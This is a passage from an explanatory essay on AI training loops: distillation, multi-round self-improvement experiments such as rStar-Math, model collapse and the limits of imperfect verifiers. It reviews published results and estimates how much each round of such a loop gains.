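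The savings apply only to the last ten points. The earlier stage of ordinary distillation took about seven times as much compute as the on-policy stage, including the compute used to run the teacher. The 2-million figure is also an extrapolation, and the comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

A second experiment does separate the compute needed to find a skill from the compute needed to copy it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The teacher took 70 steps of reinforcement learning to reach its final level, which the student matched in fewer than 10 steps. Thinking Machines estimates that copying the skill took 50 to 100 times less compute overall. A student trained on 5,120 attempts at a single problem also roughly matched the teacher.

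Thinking Machines' explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute trying out strategies until one works, and another model can then learn that strategy with little compute. This suggests that when the student has the same design as the teacher, amplification accounts for most of the compute in a round of the data loop. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that labs using on-policy distillation all justify it by the feedback it gives on every token.

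On-policy distillation may also help with a problem Nathan Lambert has raised, that improving one ability damages others. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, mixed with general chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. After on-policy distillation with the original model as teacher, the scores were 41% and 83%.

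The scores all reach zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so the method aims only to make the student equal to the teacher. To improve on its best model, a developer needs an amplified version of that model as the teacher, such as the hinted teacher that Lambert described. Kaur, Ri and colleagues tried this with five reasoning models in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), giving the teacher copies extra information such as a worked solution. The training lowered accuracy on difficult mathematics competitions by up to 17% in relative terms.

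Training a model on its own answers without amplification can also harm it. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a set of general prompts, then trained it on the unfiltered answers. Its ability to follow instructions declined at every practical learning rate. The researchers suggest that this happens because any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so each update moves the model slightly away from them. A loop therefore makes progress only if the gain from amplification exceeds this loss.

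### When small students learn less from better traces

DeepSeek's results suggest that smaller students retain less. But other experiments found that a small student can do worse with a stronger teacher than with a weaker one. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) call this the small model learnability gap in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*.

They trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores on five benchmarks. One comparison used long traces from a reasoning model against short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. Another used solutions from a 72-billion teacher against those from a 3-billion one. The table gives the difference in points for the six Qwen students:

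| Student's weights | Long traces minus short solutions | Large teacher minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |

The four Llama students showed a similar pattern. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general one, so Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the background knowledge to follow a long argument. Mixing the data also helped. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, compared with 40.3 on long traces alone and 43.4 on short ones.

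Some of the gap may come from how Li and colleagues tested the students. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always chooses its most probable next token, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek avoided greedy decoding because it made models with long answers repeat themselves more. A small student that falls into repetition runs out of tokens and gets no credit, even if it could have solved the problem.

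Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, found evidence that unfinished answers lower students' accuracy. They blended the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions to make teachers whose solutions ranged from long to short, then trained three students with 0.5 to 1 billion weights on those solutions. Students trained on shorter solutions were more accurate, mostly because they finished more answers within the length limit. Among finished answers, their accuracy was usually lower, though students trained on long solutions had finished fewer and easier problems.

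These students also scored below their untrained versions in 41 of 54 settings, including some in which the teacher wrote only short answers. They picked up the teacher's hesitations and long inner monologue but did not get better at mathematics. Kim and colleagues largely suppressed this style by removing much of the change that training had made to the weights (47–72% by one measure), but none of their edits raised average accuracy above the untrained level.

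The training set was small, with at most 2,261 problems, and was limited to those that every version of the teacher could solve. By contrast, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student started from a model specialized in mathematics, trained on 800,000 samples, and reached 83.9% on MATH-500. Small students can therefore learn from long traces, given enough data and suitable prior training.

Some theoretical work still supports a limit on what a student can learn from its teacher. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified problem in which a student learns to sort examples into two classes from a teacher's labels. A student with too little capacity learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent, even if the data contains more. *DOPD* (2026) cites studies that found the same problem with very strong teachers in on-policy distillation.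 *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses one remedy, which is to start with a weaker teacher and switch to stronger ones as the student improves.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) is more sceptical about how much the gap matters. It found that when one teacher is much better than another, the benefit of the stronger teacher outweighs any mismatch in size with the student. On a few tasks, including one about spotting invalid arguments, distillation had little effect, and neither the student's size nor the teacher's strength reliably predicted the result.

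In these experiments, the harm from long traces disappeared somewhere between 3 and 7 billion weights, which is reassuring for a leading developer whose models are much larger, but that threshold probably depends on the difficulty of the traces. If amplification makes a model perform like one many times larger, its student faces the same kind of gap as a small model learning from a large one, and the gap widens with more amplification. Ord worries for this reason that each student might need many more weights than the last. Experiments on small models and competition mathematics cannot establish where the limit lies for a frontier model.

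### Students compared with their teachers

None of DeepSeek's six smaller models clearly beat Dev2, the model that generated their training traces. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 4 rating points higher than Dev2 on Codeforces, effectively a tie, and lower on the other four tests.

Dev3 is a better test because it has the same size and base model as Dev2. It scored 4.1 points higher than Dev2 on AIME 2024, 59 rating points higher on Codeforces and 0.5 points lower on MATH-500. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so Dev3's lead there is about one question. Dev3 also did worse than Dev2 on some knowledge tests, scoring 24.9% against 28.2% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 86.4% against 91.9% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark.

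Dev3's small lead has two possible sources, whose effects cannot be separated using the scores. DeepSeek had filtered Dev2's traces for correctness, so Dev3 learned from an amplified Dev2, as the data loop requires. But about a quarter of Dev3's training samples came from elsewhere, including software-engineering examples that probably explain most of its jump from 25.6% to 44.8% on Aider, a code-editing test.

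DeepSeek's student models are good evidence that one round of distillation can transfer much of a large model's reasoning skill to a smaller one, but they don't establish that a student can outperform its teacher. Showing that would require a student of the same size as its teacher, trained only on the teacher's filtered traces, to beat the teacher by a clear margin on new problems without using more tokens per answer.

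## Experiments that repeat the loop

A single round of distillation cannot show whether gains compound, so several groups have run the loop repeatedly.

The idea is older than reasoning models. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning for each question, trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process with the improved model. Questions the model always got wrong would never have entered the training data, so the researchers also showed it the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues ran a similar loop, ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models. Training on a model's own correct solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, but most of the gain came in the first round. Further rounds added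 little in competition mathematics, and a second round lowered the score on coding problems.

### Four rounds of rStar-Math

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran four rounds of the loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. It used a Monte Carlo tree search, like AlphaGo Zero's, but searched over the steps of a solution instead of moves in a game. At each step the model proposes several continuations, each with a short piece of reasoning and Python code to carry it out, and the search drops any whose code doesn't run. Every step on a path gains a point if the path reaches the right answer and loses a point if it reaches a wrong one. After 16 or more passes, the steps that often led to the right answer have the highest scores. For each problem, the researchers then trained the model on the two correct solutions with the highest average step scores.

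DeepSeek had given up on a similar search, partly because it was hard to train a network to estimate the value of an unfinished answer. Guan and colleagues made the training easier by having their reward model, which also has 7 billion weights, learn which of two steps is better instead of predicting an exact score. This model guided the search from the third round on.

The table shows the results for each round. The averages give equal weight to the seven mathematics benchmarks, and the third column covers the hardest of the 747,000 training problems.

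| Round | Source of the training solutions | Olympiad-level problems solved | MATH benchmark, model alone | Average, model alone | Average, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 58.8% | 41.1% | |
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 236 billion weights | 21.0% | 69.6% | 46.8% | 53.6% |
| 2 | Round 1 model | 56.0% | 73.6% | 50.3% | 70.0% |
| 3 | Round 2 model and reward model | 62.2% | 75.8% | 54.8% | 71.9% |
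| 4 | Round 3 models, with more search | 80.6% | 78.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |

The gains after the first round seem to decline on the MATH benchmark, a set of competition problems (4.0, 2.2 and 2.6 points), but not across all seven benchmarks (about 3.5, 4.5 and 3.5 points). The last gain took extra inference, though, because problems still unsolved after 16 passes in the fourth round received 64 more, and then up to 128 if necessary.

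These figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the gain from search the next model retains. After round 2, search raised the model's average from 50.3% to 70.0%, a gain of 19.7 points. The round 3 model, trained on solutions found this way, reached 54.8% without search, so it retained about 23% of that gain. In round 4 the share was about 20%. The true shares were probably lower, because the search could also use the answer key during training, which made the teacher stronger than in the tests. Round 2 is not comparable, because the first reward model was unreliable.

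Distillation therefore captured a small but roughly steady share of the gain from amplification in each round. After four rounds, search still added 17 points, much as it still made AlphaGo Zero far stronger when that program stopped improving.

By round 4, the search had solved 90% of the training problems. The researchers checked 20 of the remaining ones by hand and found that the answer key was wrong for 19. They concluded that the remaining problems were of poor quality and stopped the loop.

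Guan and colleagues used a model with more than 30 times as many weights as their small model to write the solutions for the first round, although they describe their result as achieved "without distillation from superior models". That round accounts for 10.8 of the 19.6 points that the small model gained on MATH without search, but only about a third of its average gain across the seven benchmarks. The researchers also used GPT-4 to write additional competition problems. Measuring how much the later rounds depended on this help would require a run that started from the small model's own solutions.

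The outside model doesn't explain all of the improvement. By round 4, the small model without search scored higher than DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, its first teacher, on five of the seven benchmarks. It scored lower on AMC, a high-school competition, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Its GSM8K score fell from 91.6% to 88.4% in the first round and never fully recovered. The researchers also report large gains for three other small models, but these learned from solutions that the main model produced in its fourth round, so they are further examples of one-round distillation.

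One comparison isolates the contribution of the search. Guan and colleagues trained the original 7-billion-weight model on three sets of solutions by the round 3 model, which itself averaged 54.8% on the seven benchmarks:

| How they chose two correct solutions per problem | Student's average |
|---|---|
| At random | 51.6% |
| From 32 attempts, using a reward model that scores whole solutions | 54.4% |
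| Through the step-by-step search | 58.2% |

Filtering for correct answers alone produced a student worse than the model it learned from, ranking whole solutions produced one about as good, and only the search produced a better one. So, at least at this scale, keeping a loop going requires training data that is not only correct but also better than what the model usually writes.

Guan and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025.

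### A loop in pretraining

*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to pretraining without an outside teacher. The method finds pairs of related documents in the pretraining data and trains a model to write one document of each pair from the other. The model then writes many new documents, which join the original ones in a new pretraining run. A model of 3 billion weights trained this way did better than one that used the same compute to repeat the original documents, and gained a substantial part of what a model would gain from 20 times as much real text.

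The new documents contain no facts from outside the original collection, so the benefit probably comes from making connections between documents easier to learn. The experiment had only one round and no verifier, so it provides no evidence about whether a second round would help. It does suggest that a developer running short of text could get more out of the same collection. Toby Ord thought inference during training might solve this shortage.

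### A teacher that changes at every step

In rStar-Math, a round meant solving hundreds of thousands of problems and training a new model. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, from Meta, describes a loop with much shorter rounds, each consisting of one training step on 16 math problems.

The student model learns by on-policy distillation from a teacher, a copy of itself that also sees the beginning of a correct solution. After each step, the improved student becomes the new teacher. The model also writes shorter versions of its answers and trains on those that are still correct.

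Earlier versions of the method kept the original model as the teacher throughout, which made training stable but limited what the student could learn. When a student gave a wrong answer, this fixed teacher assigned a 94.5% probability to ending the response there, even though it had access to the correct solution. When a response did continue and reconsider the answer, the teacher assigned a probability of only 22% to the word that began the reconsideration, such as "Wait". The fixed teacher therefore discouraged the student from checking its work, even as the student was learning to do so.

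With a fixed teacher, a model with 8 billion weights reached 41.0% on four sets of competition problems. When the teacher was replaced every 30 steps, the model reached 60.0%, rising to 63.5% with replacement every 10 steps and 66.0% with replacement at every step. Each figure comes from one training run, so the differences among the last three are less reliable than the gap between them and the fixed-teacher result.

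The gains at first grew from round to round:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Gain per 10 steps | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | | 3,922 |
| 10 | 23.5% | +4.0 | 5,016 |
| 20 | 33.8% | +10.2 | 7,064 |
| 30 | 46.7% | +12.9 | 10,759 |
| 50 | 61.3% | +7.3 | 15,959 |
| 100 | 66.0% | +0.9 | 17,561 |
| 150 | 65.1% | −0.2 | 18,057 |
| 200 | 64.6% | −0.1 | 18,225 |

Most of this gain was available without training, although the first 30 steps look like the accelerating loop that forecasters worry about. Qwen3 models can write long reasoning traces in a thinking mode or answer more directly, and the researchers trained and tested the model in the direct mode. In thinking mode, the untrained model scores 62.1% with about 18,100 tokens per answer. Switching modes and using the same number of tokens would therefore have provided 42.6 of the 46.5 points gained. The model with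 4 billion weights also ended about level with its own thinking mode, at 61.9% against 60.0%.

This also helps explain why Kaur and colleagues, who trained models that already reasoned at length, got worse results from hinted teachers. The method seems good at bringing out reasoning that a model can already do, and the gains end when there is little left to bring out.

The experiment on Google's Gemma-4-12B-IT is better evidence of a real improvement. The model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.6% while its answers stayed at about 8,500 tokens. The gains again stopped after about 100 steps. These are also the best results from seven checkpoints, so some of the difference may be due to luck.

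Smaller models were less stable. The 1.7-billion-weight model's accuracy peaked at 26.9%, below the 36.9% it scored in thinking mode before training. By step 200 its accuracy had fallen to 1.5%, and its answers were running into the length limit.

### Two cycles without an answer key

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried the loop on open-ended research, which has no answer key. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and 12 programming tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy that GPT-5.5 wrote. One task is to test a stock-trading strategy on past prices and estimate how much money it could handle.

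Amplification came from having several copies of the model work as a team. The model writes a plan that specifies each copy's role, what it must hand back, and the order in which the copies work. For a finance task, one copy might prepare the data, another find trading signals and a third test them. After the team finishes, the same model compares the result with the best one so far, explains what was better or worse, and revises the plan. After about ten revisions, it runs the best plan 18 times and ranks the results in a tournament, again by its own judgement. The researchers then remove the plan from the prompt and use the top 15 runs as training data, so that the student learns to organise such work without being told how.

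The first cycle trained on 119 runs from eight tasks, and the second repeated the process with the improved model. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the models' outputs on three tasks held out of training. The judges preferred the first-cycle model to the original in 53.9% of comparisons, the second-cycle model to the first-cycle model in 60.8%, and the second-cycle model to the original in 69.9%.

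On four public benchmarks of research skills, the final model earned 1.2 to 1.6 times as much score per output token as the original. The scores themselves rose by varying amounts:

| Benchmark | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.3% | 35.2% |

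On DSBench the score rose only 2%, so most of the improvement in score per token came from writing at least 15% fewer tokens. Score per token also differs from effective compute, because a small increase in score can require a large increase in compute. The score fell slightly on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line and wasn't one of the four research benchmarks. The change on DSBench was well within the variation between trials, the change on Terminal-Bench was about as large as that variation, and the 2.9-point rise on ScienceAgentBench was somewhat larger.

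The most visible change was that the model delegated work to a copy of itself more often. When the researchers gave it a task without a plan, the original model did this in 1 of 110 runs. After one cycle it did so in 48, and after two in 87. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning one useful habit, as when Hu and colleagues' student model learned from 920 traces to reconsider its approach. A third cycle couldn't make delegation much more common.

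Learning from teams was also more efficient than learning from single copies. In a separate comparison, a student trained on the teams' work beat the original model in 68.3% of judgements. A student trained on the work of single copies won 64.0%, although it processed about 1.4 times as many training tokens. The students had trained on most of the tasks in this comparison, so these figures are not comparable with the 53.9% on new tasks.

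### Gains in the first and later rounds

*Search-E1* (2026) describes three cycles of reinforcement learning followed by self-distillation in models that look up information to answer questions. The average score of the model with 3 billion weights rose from 41.3% after the first reinforcement-learning stage to 43.8% at the end of the third cycle. The improvement shrank in later cycles, which the researchers read as a sign of saturation.

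| Experiment | Measure | First round | Later rounds | Where gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, model alone | Average of seven benchmarks, points | +5.7, from an outside model | +3.5, +4.5, +3.5 | Had not stopped after four rounds, when good problems ran out |
| Guan and colleagues, with search | Same | +12.4, compared with the original model alone | +16.5, +1.8, +3.4 | Same |
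| *Search-E1*, 3 billion weights | Average score, points | Score of 41.3% after its first stage | +2.5 in total | Near saturation after three cycles |
| *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, 8 billion weights | Points per ten steps | +4.0 | +10.2, +12.9, +7.3, +0.9, −0.2 | After about 100 steps |
| Lee and colleagues | Win rate against the previous model | 53.9% | 60.8% | Had not stopped after two cycles |
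| Lee and colleagues | ScienceAgentBench, points | +1.6 | +1.3 | Same |

Only rStar-Math provides enough data to estimate retention, which stayed at about a fifth over the last two rounds. In the on-policy experiment, the teacher sees the solution, so its test score can't be used to fairly calculate the teacher's advantage over the student. The gain per round there rose, then fell to zero, while Search-E1's gains fell. Lee and colleagues' second cycle improved on the first by one measure and roughly matched it by another.

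The rounds in this table differ too much to give a decay rate for a takeoff model. A round is one training step in one experiment and a new model trained on hundreds of thousands of problems in another. The experiments also report test scores, but the loop equation needs orders of magnitude of effective compute. None of them ran enough full-length rounds to show whether gains shrink by a fifth each round or stay steady. The averages from rStar-Math fit steady gains better, while its MATH scores alone fit gains that shrink by about a fifth per round.

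Each repetition also uses more inference. *ReSAIL* (2026) gives a breakdown of the compute used by an agent with 4 billion weights that learns simulated household tasks over several cycles. With the researchers' method for selecting training data, the first cycle took 4.08 GPU-hours, of which training the student took only 0.24. Most of the remainder went on generating and scoring responses. A takeoff model with a fixed number of chips would therefore have to assign most of the loop's compute to inference, as Dean's compute forecast does.

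### Getting better at improving

A model can improve in every round without getting better at improving itself. For example, a student can gain four points each time because its teacher has a fixed advantage and an answer key. Progress accelerates only if the improved model makes the next round more productive with the same resources, for example by writing better training data, judging it more accurately or finding better ways to organise the work.

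In rStar-Math, a reward model judges the problem-solving model's work. Guan and colleagues kept the round 1 problem-solving model fixed and replaced only the reward model with later versions. The system's average score with search rose from 53.6% to 65.6%, 68.8% and 71.2%. Also replacing the problem-solving model with its round 4 version added only 4.1 points, so most of the improvement with search came from better judgement. However, the gains that the problem-solving model kept without search were about the same each round, even though the last round used more inference.

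In a similar test in the on-policy experiment, the researchers scored the same wrong answers with teachers from different points in training. The probability that the teacher assigned to stopping after a wrong answer fell from 90% to 41%, and the probability it assigned to the word that began a second look rose from 33% to 77%. The improved model was a better teacher on this measure, and the gains grew for 30 steps. After that, neither the teacher nor the student had new skill to pass on.

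Lee and colleagues also tested other parts of the loop separately. When the original model used plans written by its first-cycle successor, its results beat those from its own plans in 64% of comparisons. The successor had become better at planning although it had trained only on transcripts of the work itself. Judgement improved too, as agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% for the original model to 91% for the first-cycle model and 93% for the second-cycle model.

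These results suggest that the model became better at improving itself, but the evidence is thin. The higher win rate in the second cycle comes from three tasks, and the judges are AI models. Judgement had little room left to improve after the first cycle, and it may not have been the main constraint. Progress sped up less when GPT-5.5 only judged the original model's plans than when it also rewrote them. On 11 of the 12 tasks, the original model still found a plan that all the outside judges preferred to working without one, so a stronger planner mainly saved time.

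Two surveys from 2026 support a cautious reading. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the process of improvement. Nearly all the papers concern bounded self-refinement. The loop in rStar-Math is bounded because the answer key never changes. Lee and colleagues' loop is closer to open-ended because the model that judges the work changes in each cycle, although people designed the loop and fixed its rules.

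Chen and colleagues also rank the signals that such loops rely on, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. They found that improvement tends to be stronger in loops with higher-ranked signals. Lee and colleagues' loop uses the weakest signal, so its progress over two cycles is more interesting, but a longer run is needed before anyone relies on it. The classification is limited because it rests on automatic rules and one person's corrections. It also leaves out unpublished company work, which may include the most advanced loops.

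Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a separate survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, start from the principle that repeated optimisation alone is not recursive improvement. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. The on-policy experiment fits this description closely, since its gains grew for 30 steps and had stopped by about the hundredth, at roughly the level the model could already reach in thinking mode.

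## Experiments on where the loop breaks down

The loops described so far stopped for different reasons, such as a shortage of good problems or a lack of new skill to pass on. Other researchers have studied breakdowns directly. Training on unfiltered outputs for many rounds shows how the training data can degrade, and weakening the verifier shows how wrong answers get past it. Counting the problems a model cannot solve in hundreds of attempts helps show why it may never solve the ones it would learn most from.

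### Model collapse

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 geometry solutions, and only one of them uses a certain trick. A model learns the set perfectly and writes 1,000 new solutions, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of using the trick. The chance that none of them uses it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A student trained only on those solutions would never see the trick, so it would never write it. If the trick survives, it could disappear in the next round in a similar way. The chance that it has vanished is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Common methods are much less likely to vanish, so the solutions become more uniform even though no model has made a mistake.

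Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. A model first loses the rare cases in the original distribution. Later, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. They proved that repeated sampling from a list of distinct cases, like the solutions above, eventually leaves only one. Real models add further errors because a network may be unable to represent the original data exactly and training may not find the best weights.

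In one test of repeated training on model output, researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a dataset as large as the original, the next model trained on that, and so on for nine generations. Without any original text, the later models' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor.

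This experiment tested a data loop without a verifier or amplification, the two parts that are supposed to improve the data. How serious the result is also depends on what counts as collapse. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. In one well-known proof, each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, and the error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error grows because the average drifts at random, although the tails also disappear. They argue that the worst predictions unrealistically assume developers delete all earlier data after every round, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat.

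Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, had already tested the assumption that each generation's data replaces the data before it. They pretrained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on a collection of children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous data, the test error rose each round. When the new stories were added to the previous data, the error stayed level or fell. Other researchers had proved that, for a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error in the same model stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulates, because round i then adds error in proportion to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

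Keeping the original data matters here, because a larger dataset alone is not enough. If the dataset grows every round but contains only the latest model's output, the linear model's error still grows without limit, though slowly. Accumulation also worked less well for a model that generates faces, whose error rose slowly and whose pictures lost details such as glasses.

Later papers disagree about how much real data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that mixing in a small, fixed share doesn't stop the decline, and asks whether anyone can calculate the amount needed. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. However, the strongest warnings concern synthetic data that hasn't been filtered for quality. DeepSeek's Dev3,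 which trained mostly on filtered traces from Dev2, did not collapse.

Accumulating data keeps a data loop from getting worse, but the loop also needs later models to be better than the first, which requires selection.

### Filtering with an imperfect verifier

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small network on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20% of matrices. At least one of its top 50 candidates was that close for 60% of matrices, but when the network chose among the 50 by its own probabilities, its choice was that close for only 19%, so it often failed to select accurate answers it had generated.

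They then trained new networks on the first network's guesses for millions of fresh matrices. Without a filter, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original number, produced a student worse than its teacher. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The students matched their teacher when the filter let through roughly half of the wrong answers. At that level, about two thirds of the kept answers were wrong by the 1% standard, although many were off by less than 2%.

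They also proved a threshold for a simplified task with two possible labels and unlimited data. If the generator is wrong with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share φ of correct examples and a share ψ of wrong ones, the student learns the right rule when

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns exactly the opposite rule when p is higher. The condition rearranges to pψ < (1 − p)φ, which means that correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering. With more than two possible answers, the wrong ones can disagree with each other and may do less harm, so the threshold is only a rough guide to reasoning traces.

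### Why harder problems need better verifiers

Suppose a model solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt but also a share f of the wrong ones. Then

wrong share of the kept data = f(1 − s) / (f(1 − s) + s)

| Correct attempts | Verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% | 8% | 31% |
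| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 98% |

If a model makes 10,000 attempts and 1 in 100 is correct, the verifier keeps 100 correct answers. If it wrongly accepts 1% of the other 9,900, it also keeps 99 wrong ones. Further attempts add wrong answers at about the same rate as correct ones, so extra inference compute doesn't raise the share of correct answers in the data.

A loop progresses by moving on to problems that the model seldom solves. A verifier that was good enough in the first round can therefore fill the training data with errors a few rounds later, even if it is just as accurate as before.

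A second verifier can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two verifiers each independently accept 5% of wrong answers, 0.25% pass both. For a problem with 1 correct attempt in 100, adding the second verifier reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 83% to 20%. Two copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

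### Data that models grade

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared several filters over five rounds of self-training with four small coding models. In each round, a model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the next model trained on those. Some filters were fixed outside checks, such as whether the code compiles or how much it repeats itself. Others used the model's own judgement, either its confidence in the code or its answer when asked whether the code was good. The table gives scores on HumanEval+, a test of short Python programs, with the best filter of each type:

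| Model | Before the loop | No filter | Outside check | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion weights | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every filter. By the fifth round, the quarter of its programs that the Qwen model rated highest contained no more working code than its unfiltered output (32% against 33%). In the clearest failure, the model rated its own programs more highly as their correctness fell. Song and colleagues proved that if a model gives all of its likely outputs the same score, filtering by that score is equivalent to not filtering.

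They conclude that stable self-training needs outside verification. Their results support this only in part. Self-judgement beat the outside checks for three of the four models on this test, and on a second test, training without a filter worked best for two of the four. None of their outside checks tested whether a program did what it was supposed to do, and in the fifth round the compile check accepted 90% of what the Qwen model wrote. The experiment shows that weak verifiers fail, but it doesn't compare them with a good one such as rStar-Math's answer key.

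The survey by Chen and colleagues describes cases where self-grading works. One method improves mathematics, science and coding using only unanswered questions and the model's own checks of its solutions. Another improves code generation by training on the model's own samples with no verifier. But the survey also reports that self-grading often fails because rewards based on confidence give too much credit for mistakes the model is sure about, so training reinforces them. In another study it covers, models from three companies revised their own answers over ten rounds without outside feedback, and the revisions changed the content less and less. A single outside check in the third round led to larger changes again.

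A stronger model doesn't always select better training data. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then selected the best in several ways. Selection by Llama-3, which writes better summaries, was about as good as picking at random, while selection by Llama-2 produced a student better than the generator. They attribute this improvement partly to new information, since the generator had trained on only an eighth of the articles and the selection drew on all of them. Selection by similarity to human-written summaries worked best. An eighth of the data, chosen this way, trained a better model than all of the human summaries did.

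In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds on customer service for the food-delivery company Keeta, a task with no complete answer key. Their model has 31 billion weights and answers real customers. A stronger outside model reviews its conversations, finds the first wrong decision in each failed one and works out a correction. The customer-service model then trains by on-policy distillation, and its teacher is a copy of itself that can see the correction. A person approves every release.

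The failure rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, which had been doing the job. This measure may overstate the loop's improvement, because an outside model also drives the inspections that supply the training data. Accuracy in simulated conversations rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. Customer satisfaction, which is more independent evidence, was 4.6 points below the level for GPT-5.4 at the start and 1.7 points above it in the latest period. Lee and colleagues' loop, by contrast, relied on the model's own judgement during training.

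In customer service, a verifier can also check outcomes such as whether a refund went through. Research has fewer outcomes that are this easy to check. Chen and colleagues report that twelve leading models were too optimistic when rating a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals. A loop that trained models on such ratings would favour plausible ideas over sound ones.

Good feedback doesn't guarantee stable training either. When Jiang and colleagues trained on the same corrections by ordinary imitation, training collapsed. A method that compares good and bad answers taught the model to hand customers to a human immediately, and the model passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. The survey also reports a study of coding models whose accuracy rose and then collapsed within a single run, even though the reward was verifiable.

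### Problems the model never solves

A model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, as DeepSeek's scoring rule illustrates. Reinforcement learning might therefore make a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve new ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In a hypothetical example, a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its pass@1 is 11%, and its pass@256 is over 99% because 256 attempts almost always include a success on each problem. Training then raises the success rate on A to 80% and lowers it on B to 0.01%. Pass@1 rises to 40%, but pass@256 falls to 51% because the model now rarely solves B, even in 256 attempts.

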